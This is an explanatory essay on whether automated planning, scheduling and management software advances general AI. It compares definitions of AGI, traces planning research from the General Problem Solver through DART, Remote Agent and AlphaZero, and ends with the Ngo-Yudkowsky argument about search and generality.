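# How far automating planning and management tasks advances general AI capabilities

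## What would count as a planning or management system advancing general AI?

Automated planning and management is the use of computers to decide what to do, in what order, and with which people and resources. Hospitals use software to draw up staff rosters, delivery firms use it to route vans, and companies have more recently begun to hand parts of a manager's job to general-purpose AI models. Artificial general intelligence (AGI, or "general AI") means a machine that does well across the whole range of intellectual tasks, not just a few. Making a machine better at planning or managing may bring general AI nearer, or it may only produce a useful tool. Which is true depends partly on evidence and partly on what "general AI" means. The meaning has to come first, because people use the term in senses that give opposite answers.

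### Planning, scheduling and managing

Planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a given situation to a goal. Someone renovating a kitchen is planning when she works out that the old cupboards must come out before the plumber can move the pipes, and that the pipes must move before anyone lays tiles. Scheduling means assigning known tasks to times, people and machines under constraints, such as a plumber who is free only on Tuesdays and an oven that arrives on the 14th. Management tasks are broader and cover setting goals, dividing labour, allocating resources, supervising and correcting course. The builder in charge of the kitchen is managing when he talks the owner out of a marble worktop, gives the wiring to one firm and the tiling to another, inspects the results, and reworks the budget after finding rot under the floor.

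These activities differ in how completely people can describe them in advance. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) quotes Friedberg, an early AI researcher, who wrote in 1958 that a machine could "practice a profession or direct an organization" only if people either reduced the activity to a science so exact that they could tell the machine precisely how to do it, or built a machine that could manage without such instructions. Scheduling software and classical planners (programs that search for a plan in a formal description of a problem written by people) take the first approach, and language models take the second.

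A language model is a neural network (a very large mathematical function with many adjustable numbers) that developers train to predict the next piece of text, using a huge amount of writing. With further training, it can follow instructions, answer questions and write code. The most capable general-purpose models at a given time are called frontier models.

An agent is a model that works on a task over many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a firm's ordering system. It receives the result of each step before producing the next, so it can change its approach when something fails. Older theoretical work uses the word more broadly, for anything that receives observations and chooses actions.

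Reinforcement learning trains a system by letting it try actions and adjusting it towards those that score well. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, compare this to teaching an animal a trick by rewarding selected behaviour. A training environment is a simulated task or workplace with automatic scoring, where a system can repeat this process thousands of times.

### Two families of definition

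General capability is the ability to do well across many kinds of task, including unfamiliar ones. Economic capability is the ability to do work that someone would pay for, even by narrow means. A product can have great economic capability and hardly any general capability. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the iPhone, which generates billions in economic value without being generally intelligent. Definitions of AGI fall roughly into two groups, depending on which of these abilities they measure.

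The best-known economic definition comes from OpenAI's charter, first published in 2018, which defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". That work includes management. In 2024 OpenAI showed its staff a five-level scale of progress, from chatbots at the bottom to systems that can do the work of an entire organisation at the top. The technology news site The Decoder equated the top level with the charter's AGI. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) points out that the charter's wording, unlike that of many rival definitions, does not explicitly emphasise generality. A large enough collection of narrow systems, one for each kind of job, might satisfy it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) notes that measuring by economic value is also a value judgement, because it assumes that other kinds of work are worth less.

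The cognitive family looks instead at what a system can do or learn, whoever pays for it. Legg and Hutter, who both later became senior researchers at Google DeepMind, boiled down some seventy definitions of intelligence to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They then turned the phrase into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ), where the sum runs over all environments μ

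π is the agent, and an environment μ is any task or world that sends the agent observations and rewards and that a computer could in principle simulate. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in μ. Legg and Hutter cap total reward at 1. K(μ) is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each additional bit halves the environment's weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

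Legg and Hutter consider how the formula would score Deep Blue, IBM's championship-level chess machine. Deep Blue plays chess extremely well but is useless in every other environment, and chess carries little weight because it is a fairly complex environment. The machine therefore scores lower than a crude program that keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation. Looking ahead does raise an agent's score. In one of their toy environments, an agent can rest at the foot of a playground slide for a small reward, or climb for no reward and then slide down for sixteen times what resting would earn in that turn. A program that considers only the next reward stays at the bottom except for occasional random climbs, while a program that considers the next two rewards chooses to climb. The formula therefore rewards planning as a general habit but gives almost no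 credit for planning in a single specialised domain.

Nobody can compute the score exactly, because no procedure finds the shortest program in every case. It is still used as a concept, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) treats progress in AI as an increase in an agent's hypothetical Legg-Hutter score. The weighting is more open to dispute. It rests on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and decision-making in many environments but rejects this justification for the formula. The dispute matters for management because a hospital or a company is a complicated environment, and the weighting gives such environments almost no influence on the total.

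Chollet, then a researcher at Google, proposed measuring how efficiently a system acquires new skills over some range of tasks, rather than how skilled it already is. His measure takes into account what the system knew at the outset, how much practice it had, and how far the tasks differ from what it practised on. If two assistants with the same background knowledge spend a week in an unfamiliar firm, the more intelligent is the one who does the job better at the end. Unless a test controls for prior knowledge and practice, Chollet argues, developers can reach any level of skill by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying unlimited training data. Skill gained that way is a product of the engineers' intelligence and doesn't show that the program is intelligent.

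Chollet's formal definition allows for economic considerations. It includes a function that assigns a value to skill at each task, and he says this value is subjective. Someone who cared mostly about management could give management tasks the most weight, but the measure would still depend on how little preparation the system needed. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) doubts that the everyday notion of intelligence reduces to this kind of efficiency, though it accepts efficient learning as one sign of intelligence.

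For Hendrycks and colleagues, an AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They test for it with tasks adapted from the test batteries psychologists use on people. The score covers ten broad abilities, including general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, long-term memory storage and visual processing. Each ability is worth up to ten points, for a maximum of 100. OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, scored 27, and GPT-5, from 2025, scored 57.

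This battery includes planning under on-the-spot reasoning, and the sample question is to schedule a holiday. A traveller has 14 days in which to spend four days in London, five in Bucharest and seven in Reykjavik, and must meet a friend in Bucharest between days 10 and 14. The only direct flights are between London and each of the other two cities. The stays add up to 16 days, so each of the two travel days has to count for both the city the traveller leaves and the one they reach. The solution is Reykjavik on days 1 to 7, London on days 7 to 10, and Bucharest on days 10 to 14.

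### When the definition decides the answer

Planning is worth one point in a hundred on that scale, and GPT-5 already had that point, so improving only its planning would bring it no closer to general AI by this definition. Long-term memory storage is worth ten points, of which GPT-5 had none. One of the sample memory tasks is to format a balance sheet according to a standard discussed earlier in the week. An office assistant that learned to remember such things would gain far more points than one that learned to plan perfectly. Hendrycks and colleagues call their equal weights one of many possible choices, and recommend publishing the whole profile of abilities along with the total.

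Planning has a larger part in the Google DeepMind framework that Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) propose in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*. This framework also has ten headings, and planning falls under "executive functions", together with inhibition and cognitive flexibility. The researchers compare a system with a sample of adults under each heading, without adding up the results, and expect a system with a significant weakness under any heading to fail at some real tasks that most people can do. They think a system that cannot plan would probably struggle with long tasks of many steps, although they say such links still have to be demonstrated. On this reading of human psychology, planning is close to a requirement for general intelligence, whereas the previous reading makes it a hundredth part.

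The gap between the families is wider still. A program that only ran warehouses, but ran them better than any human manager, would be a step towards AGI under OpenAI's charter, because running warehouses is valuable work. Legg and Hutter's formula would put it with Deep Blue. Chollet would ask how much of its skill came from priors and data supplied by its developers, and he says outright that mastering a given task with unlimited amounts of either brings general AI no closer. These judgements follow from the definitions and don't require an experiment. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) helps describe such a program because it rates depth of performance and breadth of generality separately. The warehouse program would rate high on the first and low on the second.

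Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, ran a similar comparison on an actual claim, that current generative systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. Using evidence from 2024 and 2025, he found that the systems met a definition based on task performance but not those based on human test batteries or skill acquisition. He could not tell whether they met the economic definition, because there was too little evidence that they were replacing labour. One person chose the definitions and did all the scoring, so the exercise is more an illustration of the problem than a measurement of it.

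A further difficulty with economic definitions is that what counts as "most economically valuable work" changes over time. *ParrotRobot's Shortform* (ParrotRobot, 2025), a set of notes by an engineer on the online forum LessWrong, gives the example of farming. More than half of the people in England once worked in agriculture, and far fewer do now, but it would be wrong to say that farm machines outperform humans at most valuable work, since they do not produce half of today's economic value. ParrotRobot would therefore measure after the economy has adjusted, and require AI to be able to do more than half of the work that is valuable by then. A commenter called robo disagreed, arguing that someone in 1800 who learned how small a share of the 2025 economy was mechanised farming would conclude that farm machines were going to matter very little. Robo would rather measure by what is valued before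 the change. ParrotRobot replied that ordinary software might gradually take over half of current tasks over fifty years, and nobody living through it would feel that AGI had arrived.

The size of an advance in management software depends on whether tasks are counted at their value before or after automation. If rostering and project tracking became almost free, the advance would be sizeable at today's values but small at the later ones, because hardly anyone would still be paying much for those tasks.

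This vagueness affected a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft. Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology were to end when OpenAI achieved AGI, and *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the attempts to define that point. According to press reports from December 2024, an agreement between the companies tied AGI to systems capable of generating the maximum profits owed to early investors, about $100 billion. This criterion is purely economic, and a narrow product could in principle meet it. In October 2025 the companies agreed that an independent panel of experts would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 they settled on payments that continue through 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress, and Willison takes this to be the end of the clause. Microsoft (2026) now describes a licence that runs through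 2032, so a date sets the limit that the definition of AGI used to set. One day before that announcement, OpenAI's chief executive restated the company's mission of making AGI benefit humanity in *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), without defining AGI.

It is more useful to define general AI by cognitive capability than by the work it automates, because if automating management counted as general AI by definition, there would be nothing left to investigate. The definition should not depend on any one scoring scheme, and how cognitive capability relates to paid work is then an empirical question.

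### Counterfactual contribution and the four routes

A project's counterfactual contribution is the difference between general capability with the project and without it, at the same date. A project can play a part in an advance and still contribute little by this measure. Suppose a team working on delivery routes invents a search method that later improves language models. If researchers on computer games would have invented the same method a year later, the team's contribution is getting the method a year earlier. Similarly, if income from a management product pays for a new computing centre that investors would have paid for anyway, that income contributes nothing. The difference can also be negative. OpenAI wrote in 2019, in a statement that Willison quotes, that building a product was the most obvious way to cover its computing costs but "would mean changing our focus".

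Automated planning and management could advance general AI in four ways. The first is through reusable methods, when a technique devised for planning or managing also works in general-purpose systems and their developers adopt it. The second is through transfer, when training on some tasks improves a system's performance on tasks it was not trained on. For example, a model that practised scheduling or office work might also become better at mathematics or medical diagnosis.

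A less direct route is to speed up AI research. The planning system need not resemble general AI. It only has to help the people and programs that build general AI, by deciding which experiments to run, allocating computing time or keeping a large project in order. OpenAI's statement *built for broad benefit* predicts that AI doing AI research will determine the pace of progress within the next few years, and such research needs managing like any other. The remaining route is through money and data. Income from automation pays for computing power and staff, and the records customers generate can become training data.

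Influence also runs the other way, since a general model may become able to plan and manage simply because it has become better at most things, although nobody built it for that purpose. Chollet illustrates the asymmetry with chess: a person with general abilities can apply them to the game, but "there is no clear path from the specific to the general". This reverse influence is easy to mistake for a contribution from automated management to general AI, because in both cases automated managers and general models improve over the same years. If scores on many tests rise together along a single statistical dimension, the general factor, their progress will be strongly correlated whichever way the causation runs. The two cases differ in counterfactual contribution. Work on automated management did not advance general models if they would have been just as good without it.

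### Three projects

Three imaginary projects show how differently the routes can lie open.

The first is a solver for hospital nurse rosters. A ward has, say, thirty nurses to spread over three shifts a day for a month. Every night shift needs enough senior staff, the law requires rest between shifts, and nobody should work every weekend. The solver treats these rules as mathematical constraints and searches for a roster that satisfies them with as little overtime as possible. It could advance general AI through its search methods, which might be useful elsewhere. It could also provide money and data, since hospitals pay for the program and each finished roster is a worked answer to a hard problem. It can't contribute through training that transfers, because the solver itself learns nothing it could carry over to another task. It could speed up AI research only if someone applied it to a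 different scheduling problem, such as allocating machine time to experiments in an AI laboratory.

Another example is a management assistant built on a frontier model, which reads a team's messages and documents, splits a project into tasks, assigns them, follows up on late work and proposes a new plan when the old one fails. Subscriptions bring in money, and every correction by a human manager provides data. An AI laboratory could use the assistant to run its own projects, which opens the research route. The software around the model, such as the part that stores decisions and retrieves them weeks later, might contain methods worth copying. Whether the training route is open depends on who owns the model. A firm that rents the model can sell the assistant for years without changing the model, while the model's own developer can train the next version on the assistant's work, where customers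 allow it. Reverse influence is also most obvious here, since most of the assistant's abilities came with the model.

The last is a simulated company that serves as a training environment. Its developers program a firm with stock, suppliers, a bank account and simulated customers. An agent runs the firm for a simulated year, a program scores how well the firm did, and reinforcement learning adjusts the model based on that score. The environment is meant to advance general AI through training, in the hope that a model that has run ten thousand simulated firms also gets better at other long tasks. The methods for scoring a year of decisions could be reusable. The simulated firm has no real sales, but AI laboratories pay for access to the environment, and each run produces data. The environment can speed up AI research only indirectly, if the trained model is better at running research.

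## Did specialised planning and management software lead towards general AI?

Reusable methods are the route with the longest record of the four, because people have been writing planning programs since the 1950s. Planning research contributed to general AI by this route if today's general-purpose models would be weaker, or would have arrived later, without its techniques.

### From the General Problem Solver to PDDL

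Allen Newell and Herbert Simon first ran their General Problem Solver (GPS) in 1957. It solved a range of puzzles, but the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) considers it more significant that GPS solved them by simulating how a person would. According to the University of Texas at Austin's *General Problem Solver (GPS)*, the program needs a starting state, a goal, a set of operators that change one state into another, and a table linking each kind of difference between states to the operators that may reduce it.

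Suppose a woman in Boston has to be in Denver. The difference is a large distance, which the table links to flying. To fly, she must be at the airport, so getting there becomes a new goal. The airport is only a small distance away, which the table links to taking a taxi. Newell and Simon called this method means-ends analysis.

GPS was general in that it used the same search procedure for symbolic logic as for a river-crossing puzzle, but someone still had to write the operators and the table for every new subject. The biographical memoir *Allen Newell* describes how Newell went on to work on the "limitations and inflexibilities" that kept GPS and similar programs from growing into a general theory of the mind. That work ended in Soar, a single architecture for all of cognition. *The Research of Allen Newell* (Laird and Rosenbloom, 1992) presents his whole career as the pursuit of one question,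 the nature of the human mind. Capable people spent over thirty years trying to get from a problem solver to general intelligence, but today's frontier models do not descend from Soar.

Planning became a field of its own at the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), where Nilsson and Fikes (1970) described STRIPS, a planner that combined search with theorem proving. The US defence research agency ARPA (later DARPA) and NASA paid for the work. Fikes and Nilsson later traced part of the design to the General Problem Solver (GPS) tradition that Fikes brought from Carnegie Mellon University. STRIPS made plans for Shakey, a wheeled, camera-equipped robot that moved between rooms and pushed boxes.

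Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) explain that STRIPS arranged preprogrammed actions into a sequence, and a companion program, PLANEX, supervised the robot as it carried them out. They also added a form of learning that let the system generalise a finished plan and store it as a single "macro action", so that a solution for one box and one doorway could serve for others. The system could still make plans only about the rooms, doors and boxes.

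STRIPS lasted longest as a notation for planning problems. Fikes and Nilsson recall that planning research kept to its simple formulation for many years. In 1998 Drew McDermott and colleagues turned that tradition into a common language, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL), for the first international planning competition. One PDDL file describes a domain's kinds of object and available actions, and another describes a particular problem. Any planner that reads PDDL can attempt any problem written in it, including problems the planner's programmers have never seen. Researchers call such planners domain-independent because their search code contains nothing about particular domains, such as trucks or satellites. A person writes that information in the domain file.

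### How a classical planner works

Suppose a delivery firm has 2 trucks, 5 cities with a road between every pair, and 10 packages, and that a truck can hold any number of packages. A state is a complete record of where every truck and package is. Each truck is in one of the 5 cities, which gives 5² = 25 arrangements. Each package is in one of the 5 cities or on one of the 2 trucks, which gives 7¹⁰ = 282,475,249 arrangements. Multiplying the two gives 7,061,881,225 states. One more package would raise the total to about 49 billion.

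The programmer describes three kinds of action:

| Action | Must be true beforehand | Becomes true | Becomes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a truck from X to Y | The truck is in X | The truck is in Y | The truck is in X |
| Load a package in X | The package and the truck are in X | The package is on the truck | The package is in X |
| Unload a package in X | The package is on the truck, and the truck is in X | The package is in X | The package is on the truck |

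With actual trucks, cities and packages filled in, these become 240 specific actions (40 drives, 100 loads and 100 unloads). The planner starts from the initial state and finds the actions whose conditions hold. It works out the state that each would produce and checks whether every package is where it should be. If not, it picks one of the new states and repeats the process, keeping a record of how it got there. How long the search takes depends on which states it picks, because there are 7 billion of them.

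A heuristic is a quick estimate of how far a state is from the goal. One of the most successful, which planners began to use around 2000, comes from solving an easier problem in which actions have no negative effects (the last column of the table). A truck that drives from Hull to Leeds is then in both cities at once. Facts are added but never removed, and the delivery problem has only 80 of them (10 possible truck positions, 50 positions for packages in cities, and 20 for packages on trucks), so the planner quickly solves the easier problem. It uses the number of actions in that solution as its estimate.

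Suppose nine packages have arrived, none of them in Hull, and the tenth is in Leeds and has to go to York. Both trucks are in Hull. The easier problem can be solved in four actions: drive to Leeds, load, drive to York, unload. The estimate is therefore four. In the real problem, the only possible first actions are eight drives, because each of the two trucks can go to any of the four other cities. Driving a truck to Derby or Bath leaves the estimate at four, while driving it to Leeds lowers the estimate to three.

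The estimate also falls, wrongly, to three if the truck drives to York. In the easier problem, the truck still counts as being in York after it drives on to Leeds, so it can load the package in Leeds and unload it in York without driving back. The true distance from that state is still four. The error shows up one step later, when loading the package in Leeds lowers the estimate to two but no action from York lowers it below three. The search therefore continues from Leeds and finishes in two more steps, having examined a few dozen states at most.

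No trick of this kind works on every problem. Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether a STRIPS-style problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, using memory that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the problem's description. "Complete" means that planning is at least as hard as anything else in the class. A method that solved every planning problem quickly could therefore be used to solve all the others quickly, and most researchers believe that no such method exists. Part of the difficulty is that a problem with a short description can have a very long solution. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle, in which a player moves discs between three pegs without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one, takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves for n discs. The puzzle with thirty discs can be described on one page but takes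 over a billion moves.

This result applies to the worst case, and many practical problems are much easier. For the delivery firm, only the shortest plan is hard to find. The firm can always find some plan by fetching packages one at a time, using at most four actions for each.

### What the deployed systems did

The Hubble Space Telescope needed a scheduler because it had thousands of observations to fit in, and the Earth blocks its view of most targets for part of every orbit. Mark Johnston and colleagues at the Space Telescope Science Institute built one called Spike. An early version used a kind of neural network that worked surprisingly well, and researchers who studied why found a simple rule, min-conflicts, that did the same job. The rule starts with a full schedule that contains clashes, picks an observation involved in a clash, moves it to the slot where it clashes least, and repeats.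 Russell and Norvig's standard textbook on AI reports that min-conflicts cut the time needed to schedule a week of observations from three weeks to about ten minutes. The same rule can place a million queens on a million-by-million chessboard so that none attacks another, after about fifty repairs to a sensible first attempt.

Hubble's scheduler is therefore an example of the methods route, at least for its first few steps. A practical job produced a technique that also solved unrelated problems, but someone had already written all of those problems down as variables and constraints.

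The Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) is more famous. US military planners used it in the winter of 1990–91 to plan transport for the Gulf War. Roland (2002), in *Strategic Computing*, a history of DARPA's machine intelligence programme of 1983 to 1993, credits it with helping to move the Army's VII Corps from Europe to the Persian Gulf. DART's builders, Berliner, Thacker and McCormack (1992), write in *Dynamic Analysis and Replanning Tool (DART) Final Functional Description* that the functions it supported "are not new capabilities". Planners had previously lacked modern workstations, a relational database and graphical displays. They had often waited days between running a simulation and being able to change the plan in response, but with DART and similar tools they waited minutes. The time needed for routine plan analysis as a whole fell less, from about three days to one.

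People often claim that DART repaid everything DARPA had ever spent on AI. Hedberg (2002) attributes the claim to Victor Reis, a director of DARPA, and gives the payback time as a few months. The US Commerce Department's 1994 *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* makes the same claim about thirty years of the agency's AI spending, but qualifies it with "reportedly" and gives no calculation. Tate (1996), in *Smart Planning*, cites the Commerce Department for a much larger claim, that DART repaid all US government investment in AI research over thirty years. Roland writes only that DART "is said to" have justified the AI spending within the 1983–93 programme.

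So the claim has at least three versions with different sums to repay, and none of these works shows how much DART saved. The amount would have to be large, since the Commerce Department put the Defense Department's spending on AI research at about $125 million a year between 1989 and 1994. DART may well have been very valuable to an army short of time, and it could more easily have repaid the roughly $66 million that Tate gives for the whole planning initiative to which it belonged. The larger claim is unproven, and it would concern only economic capability, much of which came from better computers and displays, according to DART's builders. SOCAP, an SRI system that did use AI methods to generate military plans, was linked with DART for a demonstration in January 1992, after the war.

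Remote Agent is better evidence of what automated planning itself could do. In May 1999 it took control of NASA's Deep Space 1, a spacecraft about 96 million kilometres from Earth. Controllers on the ground sent goals, and a planner on board worked out the detailed steps. A second program carried out the steps, and a third diagnosed faults by comparing the spacecraft's readings with a model of how its parts should behave. Muscettola (2000), in *Planning at 96 Million Kilometers from Earth*, calls the planner the first to operate in interplanetary space. According to NASA, the team ran a two-day experiment from 17 May and another on 21 May. A timing fault froze the software during the first, and the team used the second to cover what remained. JPL's *Remote Agent Experiment Meets All Objectives* (1999) announced complete success. NASA's engineers later used a descendant of the planner to help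 schedule the daily work of the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity, so the methods did spread, but to other spacecraft.

### Why success did not spread further

SOCAP gives an idea of how much work it took to apply planning software to a new field. The delivery firm needed three kinds of action, whereas SOCAP's builders wrote 50 to 100 planning operators to produce military plans of 100 to 200 actions. They also defined 200 to 250 classes and objects, with 15 to 20 properties each, and used around 1,200 predicates (statements that can be true or false of those objects). A hospital planning its operating theatres could have used the same search engine, but it would have had to write a description of its own work from scratch.

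The description also limits what a planner can represent. If it leaves out absent customers and leaking packages, the delivery firm's planner can neither record these problems nor act on them. A human dispatcher who had never dealt with a leaking package would still think of using a plastic bag, because a person's model of the world includes plastic bags without anyone having entered them. Classical planners had no way to acquire such a model. Some theorists conclude that a model of the world is the general part of intelligence, and that planning is a fairly simple addition to it.

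Researchers knew about this and tried to share the labour. The initiative behind DART built a common repository of software, data and descriptions that grew to well over 300 items. Tate reports that participants applied their methods to oil spills, forest fires and search and rescue as well as to war. In each case, people adapted the system to the new subject by hand.

DARPA's broader programme is the nearest thing to a direct test. It planned to spend about a billion dollars over ten years pursuing machine intelligence, using practical applications to drive the research. Its planning applications did well, and the navy made extensive use of two of its expert systems. But Roland writes that the separate reasoning abilities of expert systems "could not be connected in a single, generic shell" that would coordinate them. He counts expert systems among the programme's greatest disappointments,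 despite their success in planning. The same programme, under the same managers, got good results in particular planning jobs but failed at its general goal. One programme cannot settle the question, especially one that Roland considers erratically run, with frequent changes of leadership and at least eight management schemes. Still, if useful planning software naturally grew into general intelligence, one would have expected to see at least the beginnings of it here.

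### Narrow software that manages people

Firms have automated management piece by piece, even though it involves people and so might seem harder to automate this way than transport planning. In algorithmic management, software does some or all of a task that a human manager used to do, such as sending a driver to a customer, allocating shifts or rating workers.

Some of these tasks, such as dispatching drivers to passengers, need little intelligence. Suppose two drivers are free and two passengers are waiting. Driver X is 2 minutes from Anna and 3 minutes from Ben, while driver Y is 4 minutes from Anna and 12 minutes from Ben. If X, the nearest driver, goes to Anna, Y has to go to Ben and the waits total 14 minutes. Sending X to Ben and Y to Anna reduces the total to 7. With twenty drivers and twenty passengers there are about 2.4 billion billion possible pairings, but a method from the 1950s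 finds the best one in a number of steps that grows roughly with the cube of the number of drivers (20 cubed is 8,000). A modern dispatch system also has to predict travel times and demand, and may use machine learning to do so, but it doesn't need a concept of what a passenger is.

Allocating shifts is related to the nurse-rostering problem, and a worker's rating may be little more than an average of customers' scores. Human managers who allocated shifts and rated workers also knew, for example, that a driver had a sick child or that a customer complained about everyone. Firms have often automated these tasks by leaving out that knowledge.

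Many firms use software to manage workers. The OECD surveyed managers at more than 6,000 firms in six countries and published the results in February 2025. About 90% of the American firms used at least one tool that instructed, monitored or evaluated workers. The average across France, Germany, Italy and Spain was 79%, and in Japan it was 40%. Many managers said the tools improved their decisions, but more than a quarter were concerned that it was unclear who was accountable when a tool made a mistake. The OECD's definition covers software with or without AI, so these figures don't measure AI adoption, let alone general capability. They do show that firms can automate some management functions on a large scale without a machine that can do a manager's whole job.

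### Search joined with learning

The case for the methods route rests on other descendants of planning research. To find routes for Shakey, Peter Hart, Nils Nilsson and Bertram Raphael devised the A* search algorithm, which they published in 1968. A* gives every state n a score:

f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

Here g(n) is the cost of reaching the state and h(n) is a heuristic estimate of the remaining cost. The algorithm always explores the state with the lowest total. Hart and his colleagues proved that if the estimate is never too high, the first complete route A* selects is a lowest-cost one. Navigation software, video games and many classical planners have used A* ever since. It is probably the most widely reused idea from Shakey.

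A* needs a person to supply both the rules of the problem and a way of estimating distance. DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) removed these requirements one after another. Its program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in 2016. Go has far too many positions for exhaustive search, and nobody had managed to write a good formula for judging them. AlphaGo learned to judge them with neural networks trained partly on human games and partly on games against itself.

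It combined the networks with Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible continuations over many rounds. In each round the program follows promising moves down the tree until it reaches a new position. It evaluates that position and then updates its record of every move along the way. In later versions, it chooses the move a from position s that has the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c · P(s, a) · √N(s) / (1 + N(s, a))

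Q is the move's average result so far, P is the probability the network initially gives it, N(s) is the number of times the program has tried a move from the position, N(s, a) is how many of those tries were this move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 1 and the program has tried 100 moves from a position. One move has an average of 0.55, a probability of 0.5 and 80 visits, so it scores about 0.61. Another has an average of 0.50 and a probability of 0.3, but only 9 visits, so it scores 0.80 and the program tries it next.

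In 2017, AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go by playing against itself, given only the rules and no human games. MuZero followed in 2019 and did not need the rules for its search. It learned its own model of what mattered for choosing a move, and it mastered 57 Atari video games as well as the three board games. Classical planning had been held back by the need for people to write a model of the domain, and MuZero removed that need.

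Search made these programs much stronger. DeepMind measured AlphaGo Zero, the 2017 version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, on the Elo scale, where a 200-point lead means winning about three games in four. The full program scored 5,185, while its neural network alone, choosing moves without looking ahead, scored 3,055.

Planning and management software deserves less credit than this suggests. Tree search of this kind came largely from work on computer Go and on the mathematics of decisions under uncertainty, and none of it depended on software for scheduling nurses or moving army divisions. The programs were also general only in a limited sense. The same learning method worked on many games, but each game needed its own training run, and a network that had mastered chess could not play Go. MuZero could learn a model only because a game can be replayed millions of times without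 consequence, unlike the running of a hospital.

Some of this work has carried over to systems that use language models. AlphaProof, a specialised system that Google DeepMind presented in 2024, combined a language model with AlphaZero's learning method to search for mathematical proofs, and helped achieve a silver-medal score on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad problems. The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek tried Monte Carlo tree search while developing its general reasoning model R1, but reported in January 2025 that it had run into trouble because text allows vastly more continuations than a board game does, and because it was hard to train a network to judge half-finished answers. R1 instead learned by reinforcement learning, writing out whole solutions and receiving rewards for correct ones. AlphaZero had shown how far a system could get by learning from its own attempts, but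 reinforcement learning was already decades old and had other sources. Leading laboratories keep many details of their current models secret, so these models may use more tree search than outsiders know.

Today's language models descend mainly from research on speech recognition and machine translation, not from planning software. The term "language model" comes from speech recognition, where engineers used the probabilities of word sequences to choose between sentences that sound alike. The transformer, the neural network design used in most of today's language models, came out of research on machine translation in 2017. Roland found that in DARPA's programme of the 1980s, the speech and language projects met or exceeded their goals while expert systems fell short. General models have since begun to match classical planners on some planning problems without containing a classical planner.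 Today's language models would probably be much the same, and would have arrived at about the same time, if Spike, DART and Remote Agent had never existed. Without the research on search and games, however, there might be no AlphaProof, and laboratories might have been slower to trust reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. By 2017, that contribution owed more to board games than to attempts to automate planning at work.

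## Does planning or managing well require general intelligence?

Spike and Remote Agent planned well without being general. That doesn't settle how planning and general intelligence are related, because people who link the two may be making any of three claims. The necessity claim is that a machine unable to plan could not be generally intelligent. The sufficiency claim is that a machine that planned well enough would be generally intelligent for that reason alone. The job claim is that nobody can automate a manager's job without general intelligence.

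None of the three claims follows from the others. General intelligence could require planning even if planning alone is not enough for it, and software might do a manager's job without general intelligence. The claims also have different consequences. If the sufficiency claim is true, every improvement in planning software is a step towards general AI. If only the necessity claim is true, better planning helps only where planning is what general models lack. If the job claim is true, a company that ran without human managers would prove that general AI had arrived.

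### Search for outcomes

Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about search and general ability in an online chat channel in September 2021. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the dangers of advanced AI. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, was more hopeful about avoiding those dangers. One strand of Yudkowsky's case runs roughly like this:

1. Doing a hard task, such as designing a new kind of machine, means finding the few courses of action, out of a vast number, that lead to the wanted result.
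2. Such a task contains many different subproblems.
3. Training will usually hit on methods that work across the subproblems before it hits on a separate trick for each.
4. Methods that work across so many subproblems also work on tasks that nobody trained the system to do.
5. Therefore a system that training has made very good at one hard task will probably be able to do many others.

Yudkowsky compares this to driving. A system trained only on red cars will almost certainly be able to drive blue ones, because the two tasks have so much in common. He also points to human evolution, in which natural selection favoured ancestors who could chip flint handaxes and outwit each other. Their descendants used the same abilities to build nuclear power stations.

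"Search" here is broader than planning. Yudkowsky counts a cat learning to catch a mouse as search, although he doubts that the cat compares imagined plans. Each failed pounce adjusts small parts of the cat's brain, and in time it catches the mouse from many starting positions. In this broad sense, the claim that general intelligence requires search is safe but nearly trivial. If general intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in many environments, as Legg and Hutter define it, then it requires some way of finding actions that achieve goals, but not necessarily one that lays out steps in advance, as a classical planner does.

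The argument therefore depends on its premises about training, and these have obvious counterexamples. Programs trained to play chess became far better at it than any person and could do nothing else. Yudkowsky accepts this. When Ngo asked what separates such programs from dangerously capable ones, Yudkowsky said the answer was not simple but that part of it was the ability to learn new domains. He also objected when Ngo summarised him as saying that an AI doing very difficult tasks would need general search: "Very very little is universally necessary over the design space." His claim is about what present training methods are likely to find first, and it applies only above some level of difficulty, which neither man specified and which might be well above that of running a small shop.

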